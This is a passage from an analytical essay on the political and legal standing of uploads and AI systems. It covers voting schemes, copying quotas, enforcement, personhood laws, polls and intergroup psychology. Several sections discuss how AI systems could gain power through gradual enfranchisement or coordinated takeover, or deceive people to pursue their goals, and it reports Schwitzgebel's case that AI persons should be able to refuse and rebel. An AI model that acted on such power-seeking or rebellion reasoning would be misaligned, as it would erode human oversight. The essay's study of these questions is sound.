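Quotas would limit copying itself. Suppose the country already has 10,000 uploads and a stable human population. Uploads that double every month would have a majority in seven months, but they would need about 95 years if a permit system held their growth to 5% a year. Enforcing the quota would require officials to know what was running on private computers, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor any hardware capable of housing digital minds. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memories of the search. They concede that encryption might make some things easier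 to hide. They also think a state could remove the incentive to make illegal copies by limiting the copies' political power, although the copies would then suffer for their maker's offence.

Weighted voting would give digital minds a fixed share of the total vote, such as a quarter, however many of them there were. With a million copies and about a million human voters, each copy would have about a third of a human vote. Copying could not increase digital minds' total share at humans' expense, but factions of digital minds would still have a reason to copy themselves, because the faction that copied faster could outvote the others. Whoever set the share would also have to justify choosing a quarter rather than a tenth or a half.

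With separate chambers, humans would elect one house and digital minds the other, and a law would need a majority in both. This would stop digital minds from voting on their own to take human property, which Hanson feared newcomers to a democracy might do. But humans would also need the digital house's agreement to tighten the rules on copying, so the vetoes would favour whoever preferred the existing law. A week of debate in the human house would also last 19 subjective years for uploads running a thousand times faster than humans.

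Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and digital minds might live under separate constitutions and deal with each other as foreign peoples do, and whether a human could opt in to the digital constitution. They leave both questions open. Separation would simplify voting, but the two sides would still have to agree on how to divide the electricity supply.

Votes are only one source of political power. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI systems become much better than humans at winning debates and avoiding scandals. They cannot stand for election at first, so voters elect human politicians who practically promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend. None of the rules in the table would prevent this, because humans cast every vote.

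### Whether old rights fit new minds

Bostrom and Shulman argue that other rights would need adapting too, including freedom of reproduction, speech and thought. They compare limits on the speech of a superhumanly persuasive AI to campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires and companies can use money to influence elections. The law might have to restrict even an AI's private thoughts, because an AI might be able to create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them. Related copies might also share responsibility for one another's actions, much as the law holds people responsible for what they did years ago.

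*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online reply, objects to applying categories made for humans to beings they don't fit. The critic imagines a Senate campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the systems keep posting. If they have moral status, the critic thinks that asking whether removing them violates their freedom of speech misses what is at stake for them. Humans suffer badly without air because ancestors who didn't mind suffocating left no descendants, but they suffer much less from being silenced. Systems trained entirely for political posting might experience silence as humans experience suffocation. On this view, the original mistake was to create minds that want something people turned out not to want, and no list of rights corrects that.

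In the comments on the *Propositions*, one co-author replied that the list was what remained of an abandoned book. He guessed that analogies with human society work poorly here, but thought reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

The objection is strong for AI systems whose needs come from training, but much weaker for uploads, who would start with human needs and would understand exploitation and consent as their originals did. For uploads, the main problem with the old categories is that they assume people are easy to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take a middle position. They agree that existing principles of justice cannot simply be extended to artificial persons, but expect that deeper convictions about fairness, equality and freedom could support new principles.

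### Enforcing the law against faster agents

A parliament also needs courts and police to carry out its decisions. If police need two hours to get a search warrant, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would have almost twelve subjective weeks to delete records, move money and send copies abroad. Even a much smaller difference in speed matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, one of the negotiators, who believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

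If police controlled the hardware, they could stop even a faster-thinking suspect by cutting the power or pausing the suspect's file. A paused upload would not experience the months before its trial. This would work only if police knew where every copy was and could reach it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an organisation of selfless agents with a shared goal could spread across several countries and survive whatever any one state did to it. Punishing individuals would not deter members who were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members.

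The obvious remedy is fast AI police, but human authority would then depend on their loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous security force. They think AI could make institutions extremely stable, because exact copies of a mind committed to a constitution could enforce it indefinitely. Humans may need that stability because, as Caplan calculated, even a small risk of expropriation adds up quickly at upload speed. But the same method could keep a tyranny in power just as effectively.

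### Human vices with superhuman abilities

An upload could be dangerous even if no AI system was misaligned, because it would start with a person's motives, which can include greed, vengefulness and hunger for power. Most people do limited damage, partly because they cannot overpower everyone else. Rawls counted this rough equality of power among the conditions that make it rational for people to accept fair terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that this equality may not hold for artificial persons, who could copy themselves and survive indefinitely. Uploads would have the same advantages.

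MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that dictators depend on supporters who can desert them, and that a loyal automated army would remove this check. An upload might achieve something similar by filling the army and the ministries with its own copies. But copies of a selfish person might not be loyal to one another, since each would want to be the ruler. Copying works better for goals that don't refer to the individual who has them, such as spreading a religion. A fanatic willing to die for a cause could therefore be more dangerous as an upload than someone who wanted personal power.

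An enhanced politician might be more cunning than any in history, but would still need followers, and they could refuse to help or talk to a prosecutor. Elections and term limits would constrain such a person about as well as they constrain talented politicians now, though they have sometimes failed to do so.

### Freeing digital minds that want self-determination

How digital minds would respond to exclusion depends on what they want. *Self-determining* digital minds want to run their own lives. They object to being property and would demand pay, legal rights and probably votes. *Willing servants* have interests too, but are content to serve and do not want independence. Uploads would start out self-determining, because the people they were copied from were. AI systems could be either, depending on their training.

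One argument holds that humans could lose control by voluntarily freeing self-determining minds. Companies might make such minds because customers want a companion whose affection feels freely given, or a faithful copy of a dead parent. As people came to see these minds as persons, governments would grant them wages, property and eventually votes. Digital citizens could then buy firms and win elections until they controlled the tax system and the army, all without anyone breaking a law. The new majority might hold ordinary human values, but if they were super-beneficiaries, they might come to see humans as an expense. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that giving AI systems more freedom might speed up a gradual loss of human control, or make a coordinated takeover easier because the systems would start from a stronger position.

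The economic part of this argument is uncertain, because if digital workers' wages fall to the cost of running them, as Hanson expects, most digital citizens would have little left to invest. Those who owned something scarce could still become very rich. The political part depends on the voting rule, since only some rules give a group more power when it has more members.

Permanent exclusion is also dangerous, because a mind that wants self-determination and has no lawful way to get it has a reason to try unlawful ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that freedom could reduce AI systems' incentive to deceive people and seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly. Simon Goldstein proposes citizenship for AI systems in response to a similar danger. Human rulers have sometimes extended the vote because they feared a revolt. But a vote would not satisfy a mind whose goals were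 incompatible with human survival, or one that expected to gain far more by force.

The two dangers are easier to balance if governments grant freedoms separately. A right not to be tortured, or to refuse work, removes a serious grievance and gives away much less power than a vote does. Restrictions can also be temporary. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting risky AI systems while the danger lasts, preserving copies of them, and compensating them once better law enforcement makes that safe. A system would have a reason to cooperate only if it believed humans would keep this promise.

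### Minds made to serve

Denying votes to willing servants seems unlikely to cause conflict, because a mind that does not want a vote has no reason to rebel over being denied one. Caviola and Saad note that some digital minds may not care about politics or even about being switched off. Giving them votes could be harmful, because a company with a million devoted servants could control a million votes by telling them how to vote.

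The moral objection is that nobody should create such a person. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, discusses Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a human girl's life slightly better. Although Klara is happy and harms nobody, Schwitzgebel thinks making her would be an atrocity, because her design leaves her unable to see that she matters as much as the girl does. He compares her to a Douglas Adams character, a talking cow that invites diners to eat it. Everyone agrees that failing to recognise other persons' worth is a serious flaw, he argues, and it would be odd if one's own worth were the only exception. He concludes that digital persons should have enough self-respect to refuse human demands and, if humans oppress them badly enough, to rebel.

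The philosopher Steve Petersen defends AI servants by comparing them to human employees. If a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, he argues, a designer can make an AI that reasonably makes the same choice. Schwitzgebel replies that the human had a childhood in which to question other people's values, and keeps the job because it serves their own interests. Klara never had such a choice, and her own interests hardly count for her. Bradley and Saad make a related point about Emma, whose makers could train her to say she loves working for nothing. Her agreement would be a product of their control over her.

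Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive. They hold that giving an AI particular motivations is not wrong in general, but that an AI's consent does not reliably protect it if someone engineered it to consent. They worry especially that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand until the copies form an enormous exploited underclass.

Schwitzgebel admits that his argument will not persuade classical utilitarians, who would probably welcome a world full of delighted servants. The argument also applies only to systems that are persons, and he doubts that anyone will settle within twenty years which systems those are. Until then, developers who build devoted servants risk creating happy slaves, but if they build in self-respect instead, they may give a mere tool the capacity to resist people.

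Pruss (2026) objects to making digital persons at all. He argues that artifacts exist to serve their makers' purposes, so making a person as an artifact treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is to let the AI live freely. The argument may condemn too much, since many parents have children partly for their own purposes, such as passing on a farm. It also applies less clearly to uploads, because an upload continues a life that nobody designed. But turning an upload into a willing servant would be worse in one way than building Klara, who never wanted to be free, because someone would have to remove the upload's existing wish for freedom.

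## Disputes among humans over the standing of artificial agents

Humans will be the first to decide whether digital minds may vote, own property or refuse to serve, and they already disagree. The earliest conflict over artificial agents could therefore be among humans, before any agent makes a demand of its own.

The most extreme forecast of this kind comes from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who led an artificial brain project at Xiamen University in China. He predicts in *The Artilect War* (2005), and in a 2008 paper summarising the book, that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions of times a human's mental capacity. The dispute would end late this century in a war that kills billions of people.

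### De Garis's argument for war

De Garis expects three camps. *Cosmists* want to build artilects, and *Terrans* want to stop them. *Cyborgs*, an extreme kind of enhanced human, want to become artilects by adding hardware to their own brains. The path to war depends on six premises:

1. Engineers will be able to build artilects this century.
2. Cosmists will want this with something like religious fervour, and a huge industry and rival armies will make the work hard to stop.
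3. Terrans will fear extinction, because nobody can predict how such complex machines will treat humans.
4. Terrans will conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking the lives of billions.
5. They will have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose.
6. Cosmists will see this coming, arm themselves and strike back.

De Garis argues that feelings would run higher in this war than in earlier ones because the survival of the species would be at stake, rather than the survival of countries. Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the clash by turning everyone into an artilect. But Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, so the first strike would come sooner as the number of cyborgs grew.

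The fourth premise is a calculation whose result depends on the sixth. A strike that killed 5 million people to protect 8 billion would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If the strike started a war that killed 2 billion, it would have to lower that chance by more than 25 points. A Terran who also counted future generations would accept a much smaller reduction, while one who thought it wrong to kill people for what they might build would reject the calculation altogether.

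De Garis gets the death toll by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). If the toll grew steadily between 1815 and 1945, it doubled about every 21 years. At that rate, a war in 2090 would kill roughly 9 billion people, more than are alive today, and a war in 2026 would kill about a billion. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as this trend predicts. At best, the trend describes how deadly a great war would be, and it is no evidence that one will break out.

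### How the forecast has fared

De Garis was wrong about the technology. No handheld device stores a trillion trillion bits, which he expected by about 2020, and AI has advanced by training on data rather than by copying the brain's circuits. But AI has advanced so quickly that the first premise looks much stronger than it did in 2005.

A bill now in Congress would advance the Terran aim without a purge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

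Its supporters do not fit de Garis's camps. They include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who take the Terran side on this question but work for Cosmist firms. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have also called for slower development. Support also crosses party lines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders, a progressive, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined the same Washington forum in September.

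De Garis expected an even split because lecture audiences usually divided between 40/60 and 60/40 when asked to vote yes or no on building artilects. Polls about the pace of AI development show a different pattern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Compromise is easier on pace, testing and licensing, which come in degrees, than on whether to build godlike machines at all.

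Violence like the predicted assassinations and sabotage has begun on a small scale, decades before the war de Garis forecast. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes two American attacks that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classes as terrorism. On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a $500 million data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later, a firebomb set fire to the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who was carrying a text that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. He has pleaded not guilty. Neither attack killed anyone, and the think tank found no link between them and no organisation behind them.

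Threats are much more common than attacks. ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* reports that a CNN investigation counted more than 100 police calls about threats to data centres in a year, almost none of which led to violence. In Montreal in September, about ten people smashed windows at the AI institute Mila and an AI company's building, and someone painted "burn the data centers" on a wall, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

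Much of this anger has little to do with species dominance. Residents opposed the Indianapolis data centre because of its water use, electricity demand and pollution, the kind of resource dispute that Smith's argument about energy would predict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, who argues that terrorism researchers have studied how extremists might use AI but neglected AI as a source of grievance. Events support de Garis's prediction that some opponents would turn violent, but not his prediction of two armed camps. His prediction about Cyborgs remains untested because no enhanced humans exist.

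### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

People might avoid fighting over what artificial agents are by agreeing only on how to treat them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defines personhood as an addressable bundle of obligations that a society confers on an entity. The bundle contains what the entity owes others (its responsibilities) and what others owe it (its rights). "Addressable" means that people can identify the entity, communicate with it and hold it to account, as they can with a registered company.

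On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies assemble to solve practical problems and can take apart, rather than a fact they discover. Leibo and colleagues borrow the idea of a bundle from Elinor Ostrom's work on property, in which somebody may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI agent could similarly be liable to penalties without having the right to vote.

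Leibo and colleagues illustrate the responsibilities with ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can proceed against the ship itself, seize it and sell it to pay the claim, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died and then harm someone. Treating the agent as the defendant would let a court seize its money or shut down its software. They doubt that requiring a human owner for every agent would be enough, because owners die or hide.

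Leibo and colleagues illustrate rights with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. They also imagine a family that spends decades with a "generative ghost", an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. It passes on her stories and helps settle quarrels. Her great-grandchildren might come to regard it as an ancestor too, and want the law to protect it.

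Leibo and colleagues expect many users to form strong attachments to AI systems and some to demand formal protection for them. These demands would cause conflict with people who feel no such attachment and see only a product. Leibo and colleagues mention American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave names and battlefield promotions to their Packbots, a type of military robot. The soldiers risked their lives to protect the robots and mourned their loss, even though they knew that the robots could not suffer.

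Companies can encourage attachment by giving a system a body, a distinctive voice, a stable personality and a long memory of the user, or even by making it appear to need rest. This may bring in more revenue, while families, employers and courts have to deal with the resulting disputes. Leibo and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on reducing conflict between humans rather than on protecting whatever feelings the machines may have. Any protection for AI systems should come with rules against manipulating users. Such rules may not prevent every attachment, because soldiers became attached to the Packbots through shared danger, without a designer trying to make the robots lovable.

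### The objection that personhood depends on a being's nature

Many people think a society can be wrong about who is a person. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, distinguish *juristic* persons, such as companies, which have rights because this is convenient, from *natural* persons, who have rights because of what they are. They trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who is traditionally credited with the idea that a monastery could hold rights as a fictional person, although it had no soul. Hoel and Aguirre argue that a natural person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They think current neural networks probably have no consciousness, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind, partly because the systems work in swarms.

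Other versions of the objection don't depend on neuroscience. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that the American tradition of natural rights rested on beliefs about the created nature of human beings.

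The flaw in the pragmatic view is clearest where denying rights keeps the peace. Slave codes settled the status of enslaved people among those who had a say, but they were still a terrible wrong. Leibo and colleagues do value dignity, which they describe as a social tool that people developed after learning how easily they could justify cruelty to anyone they saw as a mere means. But if dignity is only a tool, it protects only those whom a society chooses to include. An upload with a loving family might get rights, while an identical upload with no living relatives got none. A policy of minimising conflict would also reward whichever side threatened the most trouble.

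The pragmatic view is more useful in court, because a judge may have to deal with an ownerless agent long before anyone settles whether it is conscious. The view works better for assigning liability than for deciding whom people may hurt.

### Laws against AI personhood

American legislators have mostly sided with the view that personhood depends on a being's nature. US law does not treat any AI system as a legal person, and legislators in 12 states have proposed bills since 2022 to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four that have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. In practice, these laws mainly prevent judges from recognising AI systems as persons.

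Idaho was the first state to deny AI personhood by law, in 2022, though the law's sponsor was mainly responding to campaigns for the rights of nature and animals. As reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, the statute provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Idaho therefore could not grant legal personhood to a river, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui. The statute does not affect companies and other bodies that already had legal personhood. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's and Utah's laws prevent any government entity from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

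Later bills also include claims about AI minds. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" (*Ohio House Bill 469*) and deny them "any form of legal personhood". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. The bill has not passed. Claggett chairs a House committee that is holding eight AI bills, and he considers none of them ready for a vote. According to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, major AI regulation is unlikely to pass before the session's mid-December deadline.

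Missouri's proposed AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act would also stop an AI system from being anyone's spouse, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, *HB 1746*. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard argued that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The newest proposal, for the 2027 session, comes from Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat who wants to prevent criminals from blaming their software, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

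The wording could cover uploads, though none of these sponsors seems to have had them in mind. As introduced, Tennessee's bill excluded "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" from its definition of a person, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026*. It also defined a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn, according to BillTrack50's summary. Under such a definition, an enhanced human would keep full standing unless the changes amounted to a new species, but an upload of a Tennessee citizen would apparently have none. Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also passed laws declaring that embryos are people, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article.

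The conflict that Leibo and colleagues expect has hardly reached the legislatures. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found near-identical text in different states' laws and signs of coordination between the states, but virtually no organised opposition. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently, even though half of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance of a digital mind by 2050 at 50% or higher. The laws are not strictly permanent, because a legislature can repeal them, but repeal would need a majority willing to advocate for machines.

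### Proposals to give AI systems some legal standing

Support for the other side comes mostly from scholars. The legal theorist Lawrence Solum told Boise State Public Radio (2026) that the law could make AI systems limited-purpose persons, able to sue, own shares and write cheques, as soon as someone wanted it to. He would not hold today's models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a moral being. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also favour property and contract rights for advanced AI systems.

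According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself, which would in practice give the agent many of a corporation's rights. They see this as a first step towards human disempowerment and want humans to keep control of every such company. AI Frontiers points out that the existing bans on AI personhood do not settle whether a non-person can run a company. Ohio's bill would settle this by barring AI systems from serving as corporate officers or managers.

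AI Frontiers recommends banning particular rights for AI, such as voting or marriage, and running small trials of limited legal status. That would suit people who fear large numbers of copied voters but want to be able to sue someone when an agent causes harm. It would not satisfy Claggett, who objects to any personhood for AI.

### Public opinion

People who fear AI may still support rights for it. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on AI, morality and sentience, 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it. A person could consistently hold both views, just as someone might oppose breeding an animal that would suffer but want to protect it once it is born.

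The more recent polls measure whether people see AI as a threat. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in each. In the largest, Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one.

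Roser also discusses a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

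Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, but people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Three other polls asked how great the danger is: one by Politico, reported by The Blaze; one for ABC News and The Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*; and one for the magazine The Argument, described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

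| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May and June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

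Even the lowest figure represents tens of millions of people, but few of them treat AI as a top issue when they vote. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Most Americans who fear extinction seem far less committed to preventing it than de Garis's Terrans, who would kill to do so.

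Concern is also a poor predictor of violence. If 38% of American adults are very concerned, that is about 100 million people, yet the think tank's study describes two attacks. Violence depends far more on whether a few individuals believe killing is legitimate than on the national average. Polls are a better guide to which laws could pass. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so a politician who proposes them takes little risk with voters. Public opinion explains less about the personhood laws, because Idaho passed the first of them before ChatGPT existed.

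American attitudes are also atypical. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. A worldwide ban on superintelligence or a shared rule on personhood would need support from publics that are less worried than Americans.

All these polls asked about AI in general, whereas Leibo and colleagues expect demands for rights to come from people attached to a particular system. There could be few such people, but they could care far more than everyone else, as the soldiers did about their Packbots. Attitudes to uploads could also differ from attitudes to AI. A voter who approves of Tennessee's definition of a person might want an exception for an upload of her father.

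## Group identity and perceived threat

A voter might want an exception for an upload of her father, but she would know most other uploads and almost all AI agents only as members of a group. Psychologists have three well-known theories of why people become hostile to an *outgroup*, the people or agents they regard as "them" rather than "us". The theories disagree about what would turn humans and new kinds of agent against each other and what would prevent it.

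*Realistic conflict theory* attributes hostility between groups to competition for scarce goods. When one group can gain only at another's expense, its members come to dislike the other group. If the theory is right, people will turn against AI agents that take their jobs or raise their electricity bills, and will become less hostile once there is enough for everyone.

According to *social identity theory*, groups can become hostile to each other without competing for anything. People take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. Any boundary between "us" and "them" can then lead them to favour their own group, even if the other group does them no harm.

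*Integrated threat theory* covers fears about values as well as fears about material loss. *Understanding intergroup violence justification*, a study of Israeli society, distinguishes *realistic threats* to a group's safety, jobs or resources from *symbolic threats* to its values, norms and identity. Realistic conflict theory considers only realistic threats, as *A latent profile analysis of Germans’ threat perceptions, intergroup emotions and attitudes* points out. American disputes over AI involve both types. Residents of Indianapolis opposed a data centre partly because of its water use, while Thaddeus Claggett opposes AI personhood in Ohio because he believes that only humans are made in God's image. Integrated threat theory concerns perceived threats, so a false belief can cause as much hostility as a true one.

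Suppose that AI firms paid every household more than it lost in wages. Realistic conflict theory predicts that hostility would fade. Social identity theory predicts that people would go on favouring humans over AI agents. Integrated threat theory predicts that hostility would persist among people who thought AI was cheapening human art, work or religion. The predictions also depend on the kind of agent:

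| Theory | Enhanced humans | Uploads | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic conflict | Rivalry for the best jobs and university places | Rivalry for wages, electricity and votes | Rivalry for wages and electricity, with some of the anger aimed at owners |
| Social identity | A weak boundary, unless enhancement is visible or officially recorded | A clear boundary, softened by a shared past | A clear boundary from the start |
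| Integrated threat | Fear for equality and fair competition | Fear for jobs, and for beliefs about death and the soul | Fear for jobs and safety, and for what makes humans special |

### The Robbers Cave experiment

The most famous evidence for realistic conflict theory comes from a summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They brought 22 boys aged about eleven, all strangers to one another, and housed them in two separate groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. After about a week, the staff announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocketknives for the winning side only. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and each side raided the other's cabin. By the end of this stage, boys from the other group made up only about 6% of the friends the Rattlers named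 and 8% of those the Eagles named.

Sherif then tried to make peace. Bringing the groups together for meals and films failed, and some of the meals turned into food fights. He succeeded with a series of problems that neither group could solve alone. The staff interrupted the camp's water supply, and on another day a truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start until boys from both groups had pulled it with a rope. Afterwards, 36% of the Rattlers' friendship choices and 23% of the Eagles' were boys from the other group.

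The Robbers Cave experiment had only 22 boys and no comparison camp without a tournament, so it cannot show that competition caused the hostility. Some Rattlers wanted to run the other boys off the ball field as soon as they heard them there, before anyone had announced a contest, which fits social identity theory better. The staff may also have encouraged the fighting. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer Gina Perry describes a study that Sherif's team attempted in New York State a year before Robbers Cave, in which the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. The staff tried to provoke a feud, but the boys worked out what was happening and stayed on good terms, and Sherif abandoned the study. In 1983, the psychologists Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer found little hostility among competing groups of English scouts who already knew each other well. Competition therefore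 seems most dangerous between strangers. This is mildly encouraging about enhanced humans and early uploads, who would have family and friends among unaugmented humans.

### Tajfel's minimal groups

Henri Tajfel, who developed social identity theory with John Turner, wanted to find out how little it takes to make people discriminate. In experiments published in 1970, he showed 64 Bristol schoolboys clusters of dots and asked them to guess the number. Each boy was then told he was in a group of overestimators or underestimators, but Tajfel had assigned the groups at random. In a second experiment, he divided boys by their supposed preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy worked alone, dividing points worth small sums of money between two others whom he knew only by number and group. He could not give himself any.

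Most boys favoured their own group. Some of the payoff tables also tested whether they wanted their group to have as much as possible or to be as far ahead as possible. In one of these, a boy's choices ranged from giving 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other to giving them 7 and 1. The boys leaned towards 7 and 1, which gave their own side 12 fewer points than the first option but put it six ahead. Tajfel and Michael Billig later found favouritism even when the boys knew that a coin toss had decided the groups.

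Critics have suggested that the boys favoured their own groups out of self-interest. Each boy's earnings depended on what the others gave him, so he may have expected members of his group to favour him in return. When David Karp and colleagues paid participants a fixed sum in a 1993 study, so that they had nothing to gain from others' favours, the bias disappeared. Amélie Mummendey and colleagues reported in 1992 that people showed little of the usual bias when they had to divide an unpleasant noise instead of money, so people may be more willing to deny strangers a benefit than to hurt them.

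### How people treat robots and AI

An early set of experiments on how robots affect relations between humans had hopeful results. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reported six studies with a total of 3,312 participants in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* In one study, participants acted as treasurer of a future community and divided bonuses among its workers. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers, out of a typical bonus of about $100. When some of the workers were robots, the gap shrank to $1.29.

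The proposed explanation is that robots make people think of humanity as one group, which makes differences of race or religion seem less important. The average effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and one of the six studies found no overall effect on prejudice. In another study, participants rated immigrants and other minorities about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale if they also had to rate a humanoid robot as a possible son- or daughter-in-law. That result may have a simpler explanation, since almost any human might seem preferable to a robot in that role.

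However, Jackson and colleagues also found, in data from 37 countries, that prejudice had increased more where automation had advanced fastest, partly because of unemployment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes how automation has strained relations between native-born workers and immigrants by increasing competition for jobs. People who lose work to software may blame other people for it, especially if they never see the software. Even if robots did unite humans, as Jackson and colleagues hoped, that unity would exclude the robots, which would disadvantage any artificial agent with interests of its own.

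In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 Americans bargain in groups of three over 12 points worth real money. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human and did not know their own label. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Players facing one opponent of each kind typically opened by offering the "human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.5. Most of the shortfall came from worse terms. The rest came from being left out of deals more often, as players labelled AI were in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for those labelled human.

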